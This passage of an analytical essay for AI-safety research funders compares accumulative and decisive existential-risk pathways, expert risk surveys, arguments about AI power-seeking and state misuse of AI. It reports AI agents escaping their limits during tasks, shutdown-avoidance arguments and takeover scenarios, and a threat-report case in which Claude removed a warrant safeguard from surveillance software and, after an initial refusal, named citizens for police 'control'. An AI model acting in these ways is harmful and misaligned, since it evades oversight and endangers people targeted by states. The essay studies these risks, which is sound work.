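The first five steps resemble things that have happened on a smaller scale. The catastrophe becomes existential at the sixth step, which gets the least explanation. The scenario's engineered pathogens might be its most direct route to extinction, yet they play no part in the sequence.

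A scenario like this, or like the paperclip maker, shows that a path is conceivable but not how likely it is. Suppose, for illustration, that the world of 2040 matches her description and that each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole sequence then has a 12% chance. If the last step has only a 5% chance, the total falls to 0.8%. Other sequences could lead to the same outcome, so the accumulative hypothesis is more likely than any one story about it, but nobody can estimate how much more likely from the story alone.

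Kasirzadeh sees "no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible" than the decisive one. That may be true, but having no reason to rank one hypothesis above the other isn't evidence that they are equally likely.

### Do her replies to objections succeed?

One objection Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did.

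This explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 spread around the world within months, and the world recovered. She could have made the stronger reply that survivors of earlier collapses could trade with and learn from civilisations elsewhere, while a global collapse would leave no such neighbours. Even then, the survivors would have tools, books and farmland, so she would need a further argument to show that they would never rebuild. Permanent dictatorship looks like a more plausible ending, because a government with total surveillance could use the emergency to make itself impossible to remove. The scenario includes that surveillance but doesn't end in dictatorship. It better illustrates what she calls a weaker interpretation of her hypothesis, on which AI harms accumulate into a catastrophe that need not be existential.

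The other objection is that the model is too complex to use, because nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. She answers that the complexity is an advantage, since it reflects how the world works and shows what people should monitor. She is right that we shouldn't ignore a danger because a simpler one is easier to describe. But the monitoring doesn't exist yet. By her own account, researchers still need ways to tell when disruptions become critical, map how they interact and calculate the chance that they bring down the whole system. Without thresholds, no good news can count against the claim that disruptions are accumulating, while almost any bad news can be taken to support it.

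Researchers have begun some of this mapping. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of gradual loss of control, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of work until they can't afford basic necessities. The flowchart helps funders see where to intervene, for example by guaranteeing displaced workers an income. Estimating how likely each step is would take more evidence.

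Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a problem that neither reply addresses. He points out that in Kasirzadeh's account, feedback only ever makes the risks worse. But societies also push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules to protect its members from AI. The same harms also probably won't build up at the same speed everywhere. The European Union, for example, may absorb job losses better than the United States because it has stronger social protections.

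Kasirzadeh includes protests and allows for temporary local recoveries, but in her scenario the protests only deepen the crisis. Nobody wins a strike, passes a useful law or repairs a power grid in time. Jedlička is right that this makes the story less plausible, though he doesn't think resistance guarantees safety. A failed revolt could strengthen those in power for decades.

### Gradual disempowerment

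Jedlička makes the same criticism of Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who in 2025 described a different slow route to existential catastrophe, gradual disempowerment. They expect AI to become better than people at most work, including running companies and governments. People lose their wages and then their say in economic decisions. AI also produces more and more of the culture that shapes what people want. States that no longer need their citizens' labour have less reason to look after them. These changes reinforce one another until institutions no longer serve human interests and nobody can reverse the process.

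Unlike the perfect storm, this scenario doesn't require a blackout or a war. The economy could grow throughout, so monitoring for crises might not detect it.

The most detailed reply is *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum by someone more worried about takeover and coups. The writer argues that convincing stories of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. People who lose their wages can still own shares, and AI can invest for them. AI may produce most culture, but people with money will decide what to buy. If alignment is solved, the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies will have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them, and it is hard to see why they would let competition strip them of power. The writer guesses that everyone losing power even though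 alignment is solved is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Defenders of the idea can answer some of these objections. Shares protect people only as long as a state enforces their property rights. Culture influences what buyers want, so buyers are not an independent check on it. People can also keep formal control after losing real power. British officials, for example, collect taxes in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government spends them. These answers make total disempowerment easier to imagine, but they don't show that the guess is wrong, though it is only a guess.

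Even if the reply is right, much of the danger remains, since permanent rule by a few people would still be an existential catastrophe. A funder who accepts the reply should therefore worry less about people losing control to well-behaved AI and more about most people losing control to a small elite. That would be a reason to fund work on preventing coups and on keeping governments answerable to citizens who no longer earn wages.

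The notes also conclude that most work on gradual problems can wait, because takeovers and coups may become obvious only when it is too late to stop them, while a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help. That is true only while people keep the power to respond. Workers can win concessions by striking as long as employers need them. Once AI can do their jobs, a strike achieves little, so any protection that depends on workers' bargaining power has to be in place before then.

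### Ordinary precautions and checkpoints

Some critics accept that AI could be extremely dangerous but doubt that this justifies special research on superintelligence. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct two such arguments from articles and interviews. They use "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk.

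What they call the argument from human frailty concerns familiar failings such as carelessness, greed and lack of foresight. In slightly simplified form, it has four premises:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. We have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If people can reduce the risk in this way, and have good reasons to do so anyway, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or takeover.

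Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise. Several research teams might each act sensibly, yet their results could create a serious danger when someone combines them. AI systems might also do part of the research. A defender of the premise can answer that combining results or delegating to AI carelessly is a human failing too. But if every technological disaster counts as a human failing, the premise becomes trivial and no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

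The July break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the difficulty. One can blame it on OpenAI's failure to contain its agents, which would make it a case of human frailty. But correcting that failure requires studying how capable agents escape, which is the kind of research the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The need for this research is also the main weakness of the last premise.

The second premise also has a gap, because something can be necessary for a disaster without being practical to remove. Every house fire needs oxygen, but nobody prevents fires by removing the oxygen from houses. Swoboda and colleagues point out that people may be unable to overcome their limitations well enough. Leading experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about AI risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong, and humanity may get only one chance to deal with a hostile superintelligence.

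They conclude that reducing ordinary failings would lower many serious risks, but that extreme scenarios still need study. The part of the argument that holds up matters most for the accumulative pathway, where the trouble is largely many small failures and there is usually time to correct some of them.

According to the checkpoints argument, a superintelligence can threaten humanity only after people have passed several points at which they could have stopped it. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it access weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. On this argument, people can prevent the catastrophe because they can intervene at each point. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version, "don't build one", is the simplest.

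Swoboda and colleagues reject every checkpoint that comes after the machine exists. They argue that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, sway public opinion with persuasive content and hack into weapons facilities. It could also copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. This objection is fair because the argument's premise is that the machine would greatly exceed human ability. It is much weaker for an AI that is dangerous but well short of superintelligence, because people may still be able to cut off its resources or turn it off.

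They find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. New models have had abilities that their makers didn't predict, and competition gives companies a reason to play down risks. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 open letter proposed. Anthropic's call in June for a globally coordinated way to pause suggests that the companies' attitude has changed somewhat since then, but such a call is still far short of an actual pause.

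People may well be able to prevent a catastrophe, as the argument concludes, but they may not do so. The argument is therefore a reason to fund research on superintelligence, specifically on tests that would reveal a dangerous system before anyone finishes it and on ways for rivals to verify that others have stopped.

### What each pathway implies for research

For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for developers and plans for emergencies. Research to support this includes alignment, tests for dangerous abilities and ways to check that countries keep their agreements. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole system. That calls for research on how failures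 spread between sectors and what would give early warning. It would also make sense to study what helps a society recover, such as power grids that engineers can restart quickly.

Kasirzadeh also wants researchers to give "equal attention" to superintelligence and to the ways social risks could compound into existential ones. Her argument supports giving the second some attention, but not an equal share. Even if both pathways were equally likely, the right split would depend on how much further grants to each could achieve. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranks them differently, listing power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration among its "core problems" and gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities".

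Her call is also limited to how harms combine, and she accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that adopts her distinction, lists five accumulative risks: the erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, the locking-in of one set of values, and enfeeblement, in which people lose the ability to manage without AI. Biased court software isn't obviously among them, so a funder who wants to count correcting it as existential-risk research should ask what chain of events the correction would interrupt.

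Similar caution applies to harms that build up in private. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" more narrowly, for risks that develop through a person's repeated interactions with AI. It reasonably argues that a single catastrophe may get more attention than widespread gradual harm because it is easier to picture. That is a reason to check whether gradual harms are neglected. A chatbot that slowly made millions of people lonelier would do great damage, but humanity could recover.

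Some projects would help on both pathways. In the perfect storm, rival blocs fail to contain the crisis because they don't trust each other. Distrust would also make it harder for countries to agree not to build a superintelligence, the one checkpoint that Swoboda and colleagues consider promising. A reliable way for the United States and China to check each other's AI projects could therefore lower both risks, and its value wouldn't depend on knowing which pathway is more likely.

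## Estimating how likely and how large the harms are

Most research projects don't lower both kinds of risk at once, so a funder needs at least a rough idea of how likely each harm is and how many people it would affect. There is no record of past AI catastrophes, so the available numbers are mostly opinions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that AI researchers' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI range from Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to Yann LeCun's effectively zero. Some of the spread between published figures is real disagreement, but a lot of it arises because people are answering different questions.

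### What 272 experts expect by 2030

The most detailed comparison of AI risks comes from a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and can then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each estimate comes from between 34 and 163 people.

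Each expert estimated how much harm each risk would cause over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who put 10 points on "catastrophic" was giving it a 10% chance. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

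These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | What it covers | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, whether by misuse, accident or its own aims | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states that race each other and release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |
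| Weapons and cyberattacks | People who use AI to develop weapons, attack computers or cause mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | AI that concentrates power and wealth in a few hands | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | AI that unintentionally spreads false or misleading claims | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Mitigations lowered every estimate, but none fell below 5%, and five risks stayed above 10%: environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the three in the table with 11% or 12%.

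The order within the top five means little. The five risks have average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, and the 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, overlaps heavily with those for weapons and for power centralisation. The mix of topics is more interesting, because it includes both AI ethics (false information and concentrated power) and AI safety (dangerous capabilities). Misaligned AI, the usual source of takeover scenarios, got about 17% under business as usual and 9% with mitigations.

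### Why these are not extinction estimates

The 21.5% refers to catastrophic harm, which has a much lower threshold than extinction. A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for each person on Earth. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

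They warn that these thresholds may not be equivalent. The category treats permanent authoritarian rule as equal to a million deaths, although they suggest it might be closer to 100 million. Two experts who both answered 20% could have been thinking of very different harms, one of a costly wave of cyberattacks and the other of a global dictatorship. The category also has no upper limit, so it includes both disasters that humanity could recover from and existential ones, and the results don't show how much of the 21.5% belongs to each.

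Estimates are much lower when the threshold is higher. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. Different people made those forecasts, which may explain part of the gap.

The researchers didn't ask for a combined probability of the 18 risks, and they caution against inferring one. The categories overlap, so a single AI-designed pathogen could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and one disaster could set off others. A calculation that treated the risks as independent would ignore these connections. If each risk had a 10% chance, it would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

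The percentages may be too high because the participants specialise in AI risk, some volunteered, and they rated the risks they work on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record. When every expert could choose three top concerns from the whole list, even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. A funder can use the study to check which serious harms a portfolio has missed, but shouldn't treat 21.5% as a measured frequency.

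### Estimates of extinction

Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasters estimated roughly a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. But *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the tournament's subject experts gave estimates about ten times higher than those of its superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

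Users of the forecasting site Metaculus give an estimate close to the 3%. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, they saw a 5% chance that humanity dies out, or almost does, by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. It puts Ord's 2020 estimate for AI at about 10 points and says that industry leaders such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have mentioned 10% to 25%.

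In the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. They report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. One version asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", without specifying a date. Kauk reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high answers. A funder who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, and will then value a given proportional cut in the risk about three times as highly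 as a funder who uses the median.

It isn't clear that the survey answers deserve such careful treatment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. In the 2023 survey, for example, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. If a small change in the question can move an answer by 69 years, the difference between 5% and 10% for extinction may not mean much.

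One participant, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that the questions didn't specify how or when AI would cause extinction, or how capable it would be. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern. The survey answers that question reasonably well, but van Erven's complaint is a good reason not to treat its numbers as measurements when setting a budget.

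More recent estimates come mostly from individuals at the leading companies. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports Hubinger's estimate for the next decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two more. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because of that condition, someone who accepts the 70% but thinks there is an even chance of regulation that removes the danger should give an overall estimate of 35%. All three men chose to speak publicly, so their views don't show what their colleagues think.

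Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with far less variation than among human experts. A funder who asks a chatbot will therefore probably get an answer near 10%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

### What worries researchers most

Surveys can also ask researchers what worries them, instead of asking for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked 4,260 AI researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (10.6%), misuse through error or ignorance (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or job losses (7.1%). Another 4% named alignment and control.

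O'Donovan and colleagues object to probability surveys because they treat researchers as unusually able to foresee the future and hide how uncertain those researchers are. They conclude that policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. But their 3% figure is compatible with the 2023 survey. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The result is good evidence that few researchers put existential risk first, but it doesn't show that they consider it negligible, and the problem that worries them most needn't be the one where another grant would help most.

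Opinion may also have changed since then. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Researchers could favour that because they worry about job losses or cyberattacks, so we can't convert their answers into a probability of extinction.

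Field's survey is much smaller, with 111 respondents and a response rate of about 10%, but he asked about the beliefs behind people's estimates. Respondents fell into two groups. One sees AI as a controllable tool, expects future systems to have no goals of their own and thinks people can always switch them off. The other sees it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which suggests that "concern" can mean very little.

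Respondents who worried least also knew least about AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the paperclip maker's resistance to being switched off. Field infers that clearer explanations would help people discuss the risk. He may be right, but the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. His sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a fellowship he belonged to.

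### Where the two sides part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests said about AI risk in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models split each argument into definitions, claims about present facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgments. The study then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that don't merely follow from another disagreement.

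Of these, 40.1% were claims about cause and effect, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were claims about present facts, and only 11.1% were about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, a typical pair, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can develop countermeasures along the way and good AI systems can contain bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks a single failure could be final.

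Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and language models did most of the sorting, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. A more important limit for a funder is that the guests mostly argued about what AI will do, not how to divide a budget. Differences over what people owe to future generations would probably matter more in budget decisions.

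If the dispute over the size of the risk is mainly about cause and effect, research could narrow it, for instance by testing whether dangerous abilities emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. But funders shouldn't expect quick agreement. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts with opposing views spent months in structured discussion and barely converged.

### Doubts about the power-seeking argument

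One causal question that has received especially close attention is whether advanced AI would try to take power from people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the main argument that it would. According to this argument, people will build powerful AI agents, some of which will have aims their makers didn't intend. Because power is useful for almost any aim, these agents will seek it and eventually disempower humanity permanently.

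Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many aims, but he says the argument depends on the much stronger claim that a wide range of AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanent catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI system might value power but have other aims that stop it from harming humanity to get more.

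Defenders of the argument reply that training could give AI badly mistaken aims. In an example from Stuart Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad answers that current language models already understand such instructions better than this. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would use this method, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can know what people want without caring about it, and can behave worse during a long task than in conversation. In the loss-of-control incidents of 2026, agents far more capable than GPT-4o broke out of their limits while pursuing tasks, though none came close to seizing power over humanity.

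Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed by counting possible preferences that most of them favour keeping one's options open. In a simplified version, an AI can either let itself be shut down or stay on and later choose among nine other outcomes. If the ten outcomes are ranked in every possible order, shutdown comes first in a tenth of the rankings, so staying on is the better choice in the other 90%.

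Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a place the AI can never leave but where it has, say, 90 harmless things to do, such as counting different numbers of sheep. Of the 99 outcomes now available, 90 are in Dreamland, so about 91% of rankings favour going there. If the counting argument works, engineers can remove the danger by telling AI about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a clever system would recognise that all the sheep-counting is much the same, then counting outcomes is a poor guide to what AI will pursue.

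He also points out that training doesn't pick preferences at random. Someone who meets an old lady could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and three-quarters of the possible rankings put a crime first. Very few people have such preferences, because of how they grew up and what they learned. AI training is imperfect, but it also pushes systems away from most of the terrible possibilities.

Thorstad makes a good case that the leading arguments don't prove what they need to, but he doesn't show that takeover is unlikely. He asks whether a wide range of AI systems would go as far as disempowering humanity, but one sufficiently capable system might be enough. His objections also don't address other existential risks from AI, such as a dictator who uses obedient AI to stay in power forever. A funder who finds him convincing should lower their estimate of the probability of takeover, though his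 paper gives no way to calculate by how much.

### Comparing two projects

A simple way to compare a small chance of an enormous disaster with a larger chance of a smaller one is to calculate expected lives saved:

expected lives saved = reduction in probability × number of people who would die

In an example with invented numbers, two research projects cost the same. One lowers the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 82,000 expected lives. The other lowers the chance that an AI-assisted attack kills a million people from 10% to 8%, which saves 20,000 expected lives. The extinction project therefore saves about four times as many expected lives.

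Now suppose that it lowers the risk by only 0.0001 percentage points. It then saves 8,200 expected lives, and the order reverses.

The projects are equally good when the extinction project lowers the risk by about 0.00024 percentage points. That is about 1/12,000 of the total risk if the total is 3%, or 1/1,200 if it is 0.3%, so a tenfold disagreement about the size of the risk matters as much as a tenfold disagreement about what fraction of it research can remove. People have argued about the size of the risk for years and can consult surveys and forecasting tournaments, but hardly anyone has estimated what a particular grant would achieve.

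The near-term estimate is just as uncertain, and a one-fifth reduction in risk is probably generous. In the Delphi study, the experts thought that efforts by governments and organisations worldwide would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by a little under half. A single project would do well to remove a five-hundredth of the 10% risk, which would save 200 expected lives. The extinction project would then save more expected lives, even with the smaller of its two effects.

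The Delphi ranking can't settle which risks should set research priorities, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or how easily people could reduce each risk. They say that decision-makers might want to concentrate on risks that are both severe and possible to address. A funder who allocated money in proportion to severity could spend most of it on a problem that nobody knows how to solve, while a less severe problem with a cheap solution went unfunded.

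Expected lives are also a poor measure of harms that don't kill. Wrongful imprisonment and mass surveillance would score zero unless someone decided how many years of freedom are worth a life. The sum leaves out when the benefits arrive, which the hazard model above includes, and how much other funders already spend.

### Counting future generations

So far the comparison has included only people alive now. Longtermists think extinction would be bad mainly because it would prevent all later generations from existing. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with ten billion births per century, there would be 100 trillion future people. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points would then save about 100 million expected lives. The near-term project would still save about 20,000, because humanity would recover from a million deaths and the number of future people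 would hardly change.

This result depends on humanity staying safe afterwards. At the 20% risk of extinction per century used earlier, humanity could expect only about four more centuries if it survived this one, with 40 billion future people. The same reduction in risk would then save about 48,000 expected lives. That is still more than the near-term project's 20,000, but a modest change in either project's effect would reverse the order.

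It also depends on a disputed view about value, and forecasts can't resolve the disagreements. Thorstad cites philosophers, including Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, who question whether bringing happy people into existence makes the world better. If the people who would never exist because of extinction are given no weight, extinction is terrible because it kills 8.2 billion people, and the comparison returns to the original figures. Others worry that our descendants might suffer, in which case a longer future could be worse than a shorter one.

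Counting future people doesn't automatically favour research on superintelligence. Surveillance that let one regime rule forever would also affect trillions of people, so counting them would raise the estimated value of a project to prevent it, even if the applicants had thought only about today's citizens.

Thorstad thinks his doubts about power-seeking should matter to longtermists, because many of them consider AI the leading existential risk this century. If the risk is smaller than they believe, poverty, global health and the present harms of AI become relatively more important. This is reasonable, but a smaller risk has little effect on which project saves more expected lives. With 100 trillion future people, the extinction project would still save 100,000 expected lives if it were a thousand times less effective. It would match the near-term project if it reduced the chance of extinction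 by one in five billion.

### Tiny probabilities and the "low bar"

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm seems to lead to bad decisions. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a chance you give him, he can name a number of lives large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. Similarly, if funders only multiply the probability of a harm by its size, they will give money to the applicant who makes the most extreme claim.

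In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) addresses this objection and defends the safety rule that he and Connelly had used against *Nature*: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. He adds that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to set aside an extinction risk, and that they need extremely strong evidence because wrongly dismissing the risk could lead to eight billion deaths. Emergency departments similarly treat many suspected heart attacks that turn out to be false alarms, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

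Price answers the mugging objection by arguing that people should give weight to warnings from those with relevant expertise, which the stranger lacks. Price also argues that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny.

He is right about the risk itself, since even 0.3% is far too high to dismiss when the outcome is extinction. But a funder pays only for a change in that risk. The project above changed it by one chance in 100,000, and a real grant might change it by much less. An effect that small can bring the problem back, even when the total risk is large.

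A precaution can be sensible even if it is very unlikely to make a difference. Wearing a seat belt on one short journey will almost certainly not save your life, but it is worth doing because accident records show how often belts help. No such records support the stranger's promise. Research on preventing extinction is somewhere between the two. Experts can explain how it might help and can test some of its methods on current models, but nobody will ever have statistics on how often it prevents extinction.

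Some people would ignore every probability below a fixed limit, such as one in a million. This avoids Pascal's mugging but gives bad results when the effects of many small projects add up. If 10,000 grants each lowered the risk of extinction by one chance in two million, a funder with that limit would reject every one, although together they would lower the risk by half a percentage point.

Funders would do better to judge a programme before the individual grants within it. An applicant who claims to reduce risk by 0.001 percentage points implies that a thousand similar projects could reduce it by a full percentage point, if they didn't overlap. A funder can ask what those projects would be, and whether such a reduction is believable when the total risk is perhaps 3%. Answering still takes judgment, but the answers are much easier to debate than a claimed reduction of one chance in 100,000.

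The emergency department comparison also leaves out what else the money could do. A false alarm there takes up a few hours and a hospital bed. If extinction research turns out to have been unnecessary or useless, the same money could have gone to other work, such as preventing an attack that killed people. Price's rule is a strong reason to investigate existential risk seriously, and to keep doing so even if most researchers think it unlikely. But a funder deciding on a particular project also has to consider its cost and probable effect.

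## Judging research on misuse of AI by states

Governments already use AI to watch dissidents, break into foreign computers and spread propaganda. Research on this misuse could help the people it harms now. It might also lower existential risk by making a permanent world dictatorship less likely, though projects differ greatly in how much they reduce that risk.

Some researchers study how police and intelligence services use AI to find and silence opponents. Others track state-backed hacking and influence operations, in which governments pose as independent voices to sway opinion. Lawyers and arms-control specialists work on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with little or no human oversight. Other researchers study how a leader or a small group might use AI to seize or keep power. Much of this work is investigation, law or political science, which a funder who supports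 only computer scientists will miss.

### What threat reports document

Much of the recent evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what users ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

In Mali, one subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system called Lakana 360. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, and it flags people who use encryption. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number, leaving the control off by default. Anthropic banned the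 account, but the system runs on local computers with other models, so the ban didn't affect it. Anthropic could see the subscriber build the software but not whom the intelligence service later detained, if anyone.

In China, local police and state security officials used Claude for "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. A cyber police unit used it to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. Claude refused to write a weekly report for a user whom Anthropic linked to a police academy, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning or monitoring their movements. A state security bureau asked Claude for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic admits that in one of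 these cases Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. It is unclear whether the police acted against the ten people.

The best-corroborated case is a Russian espionage operation in which hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage. When security software recognised their malware, AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection again. Anthropic's evidence fits earlier public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies attribute that group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). In July, Microsoft had also described the group's method of attacking hotel guests' devices. The operation had a precedent in September 2025, when a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly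 30 organisations and got into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

These cases are good evidence that states misuse AI, but they don't show how often. Martin points out that Anthropic gives no broader figures on the misuse it detects, and the company says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Anthropic also sees only how its own product is used, so it would not detect an intelligence service using an open model, which anyone can download and run.

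The cases also don't show which governments are the worst offenders. Users in China, Russia and Iran break Anthropic's rules just by using Claude there, while a report on misuse wouldn't include uses that the company permits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that democratic governments have also significantly increased their investment in AI surveillance.

The effects of influence operations are especially hard to establish. Anthropic linked, with high confidence, one account to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

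It is also unclear how much AI has added to what these governments would have done anyway. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target. The lower cost is still a concern, because cost is one of the limits on repression. A Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. If a file on a citizen costs a tenth as much as before, the same budget pays for files on ten times as many citizens, including people the government would not previously have considered worth an analyst's time.

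Researchers could check whether this is happening by tracking which groups a government watches each year. No single company has enough data to do this. A funder could do a lot of good fairly cheaply by paying independent investigators to combine several companies' records with testimony from the people under surveillance.

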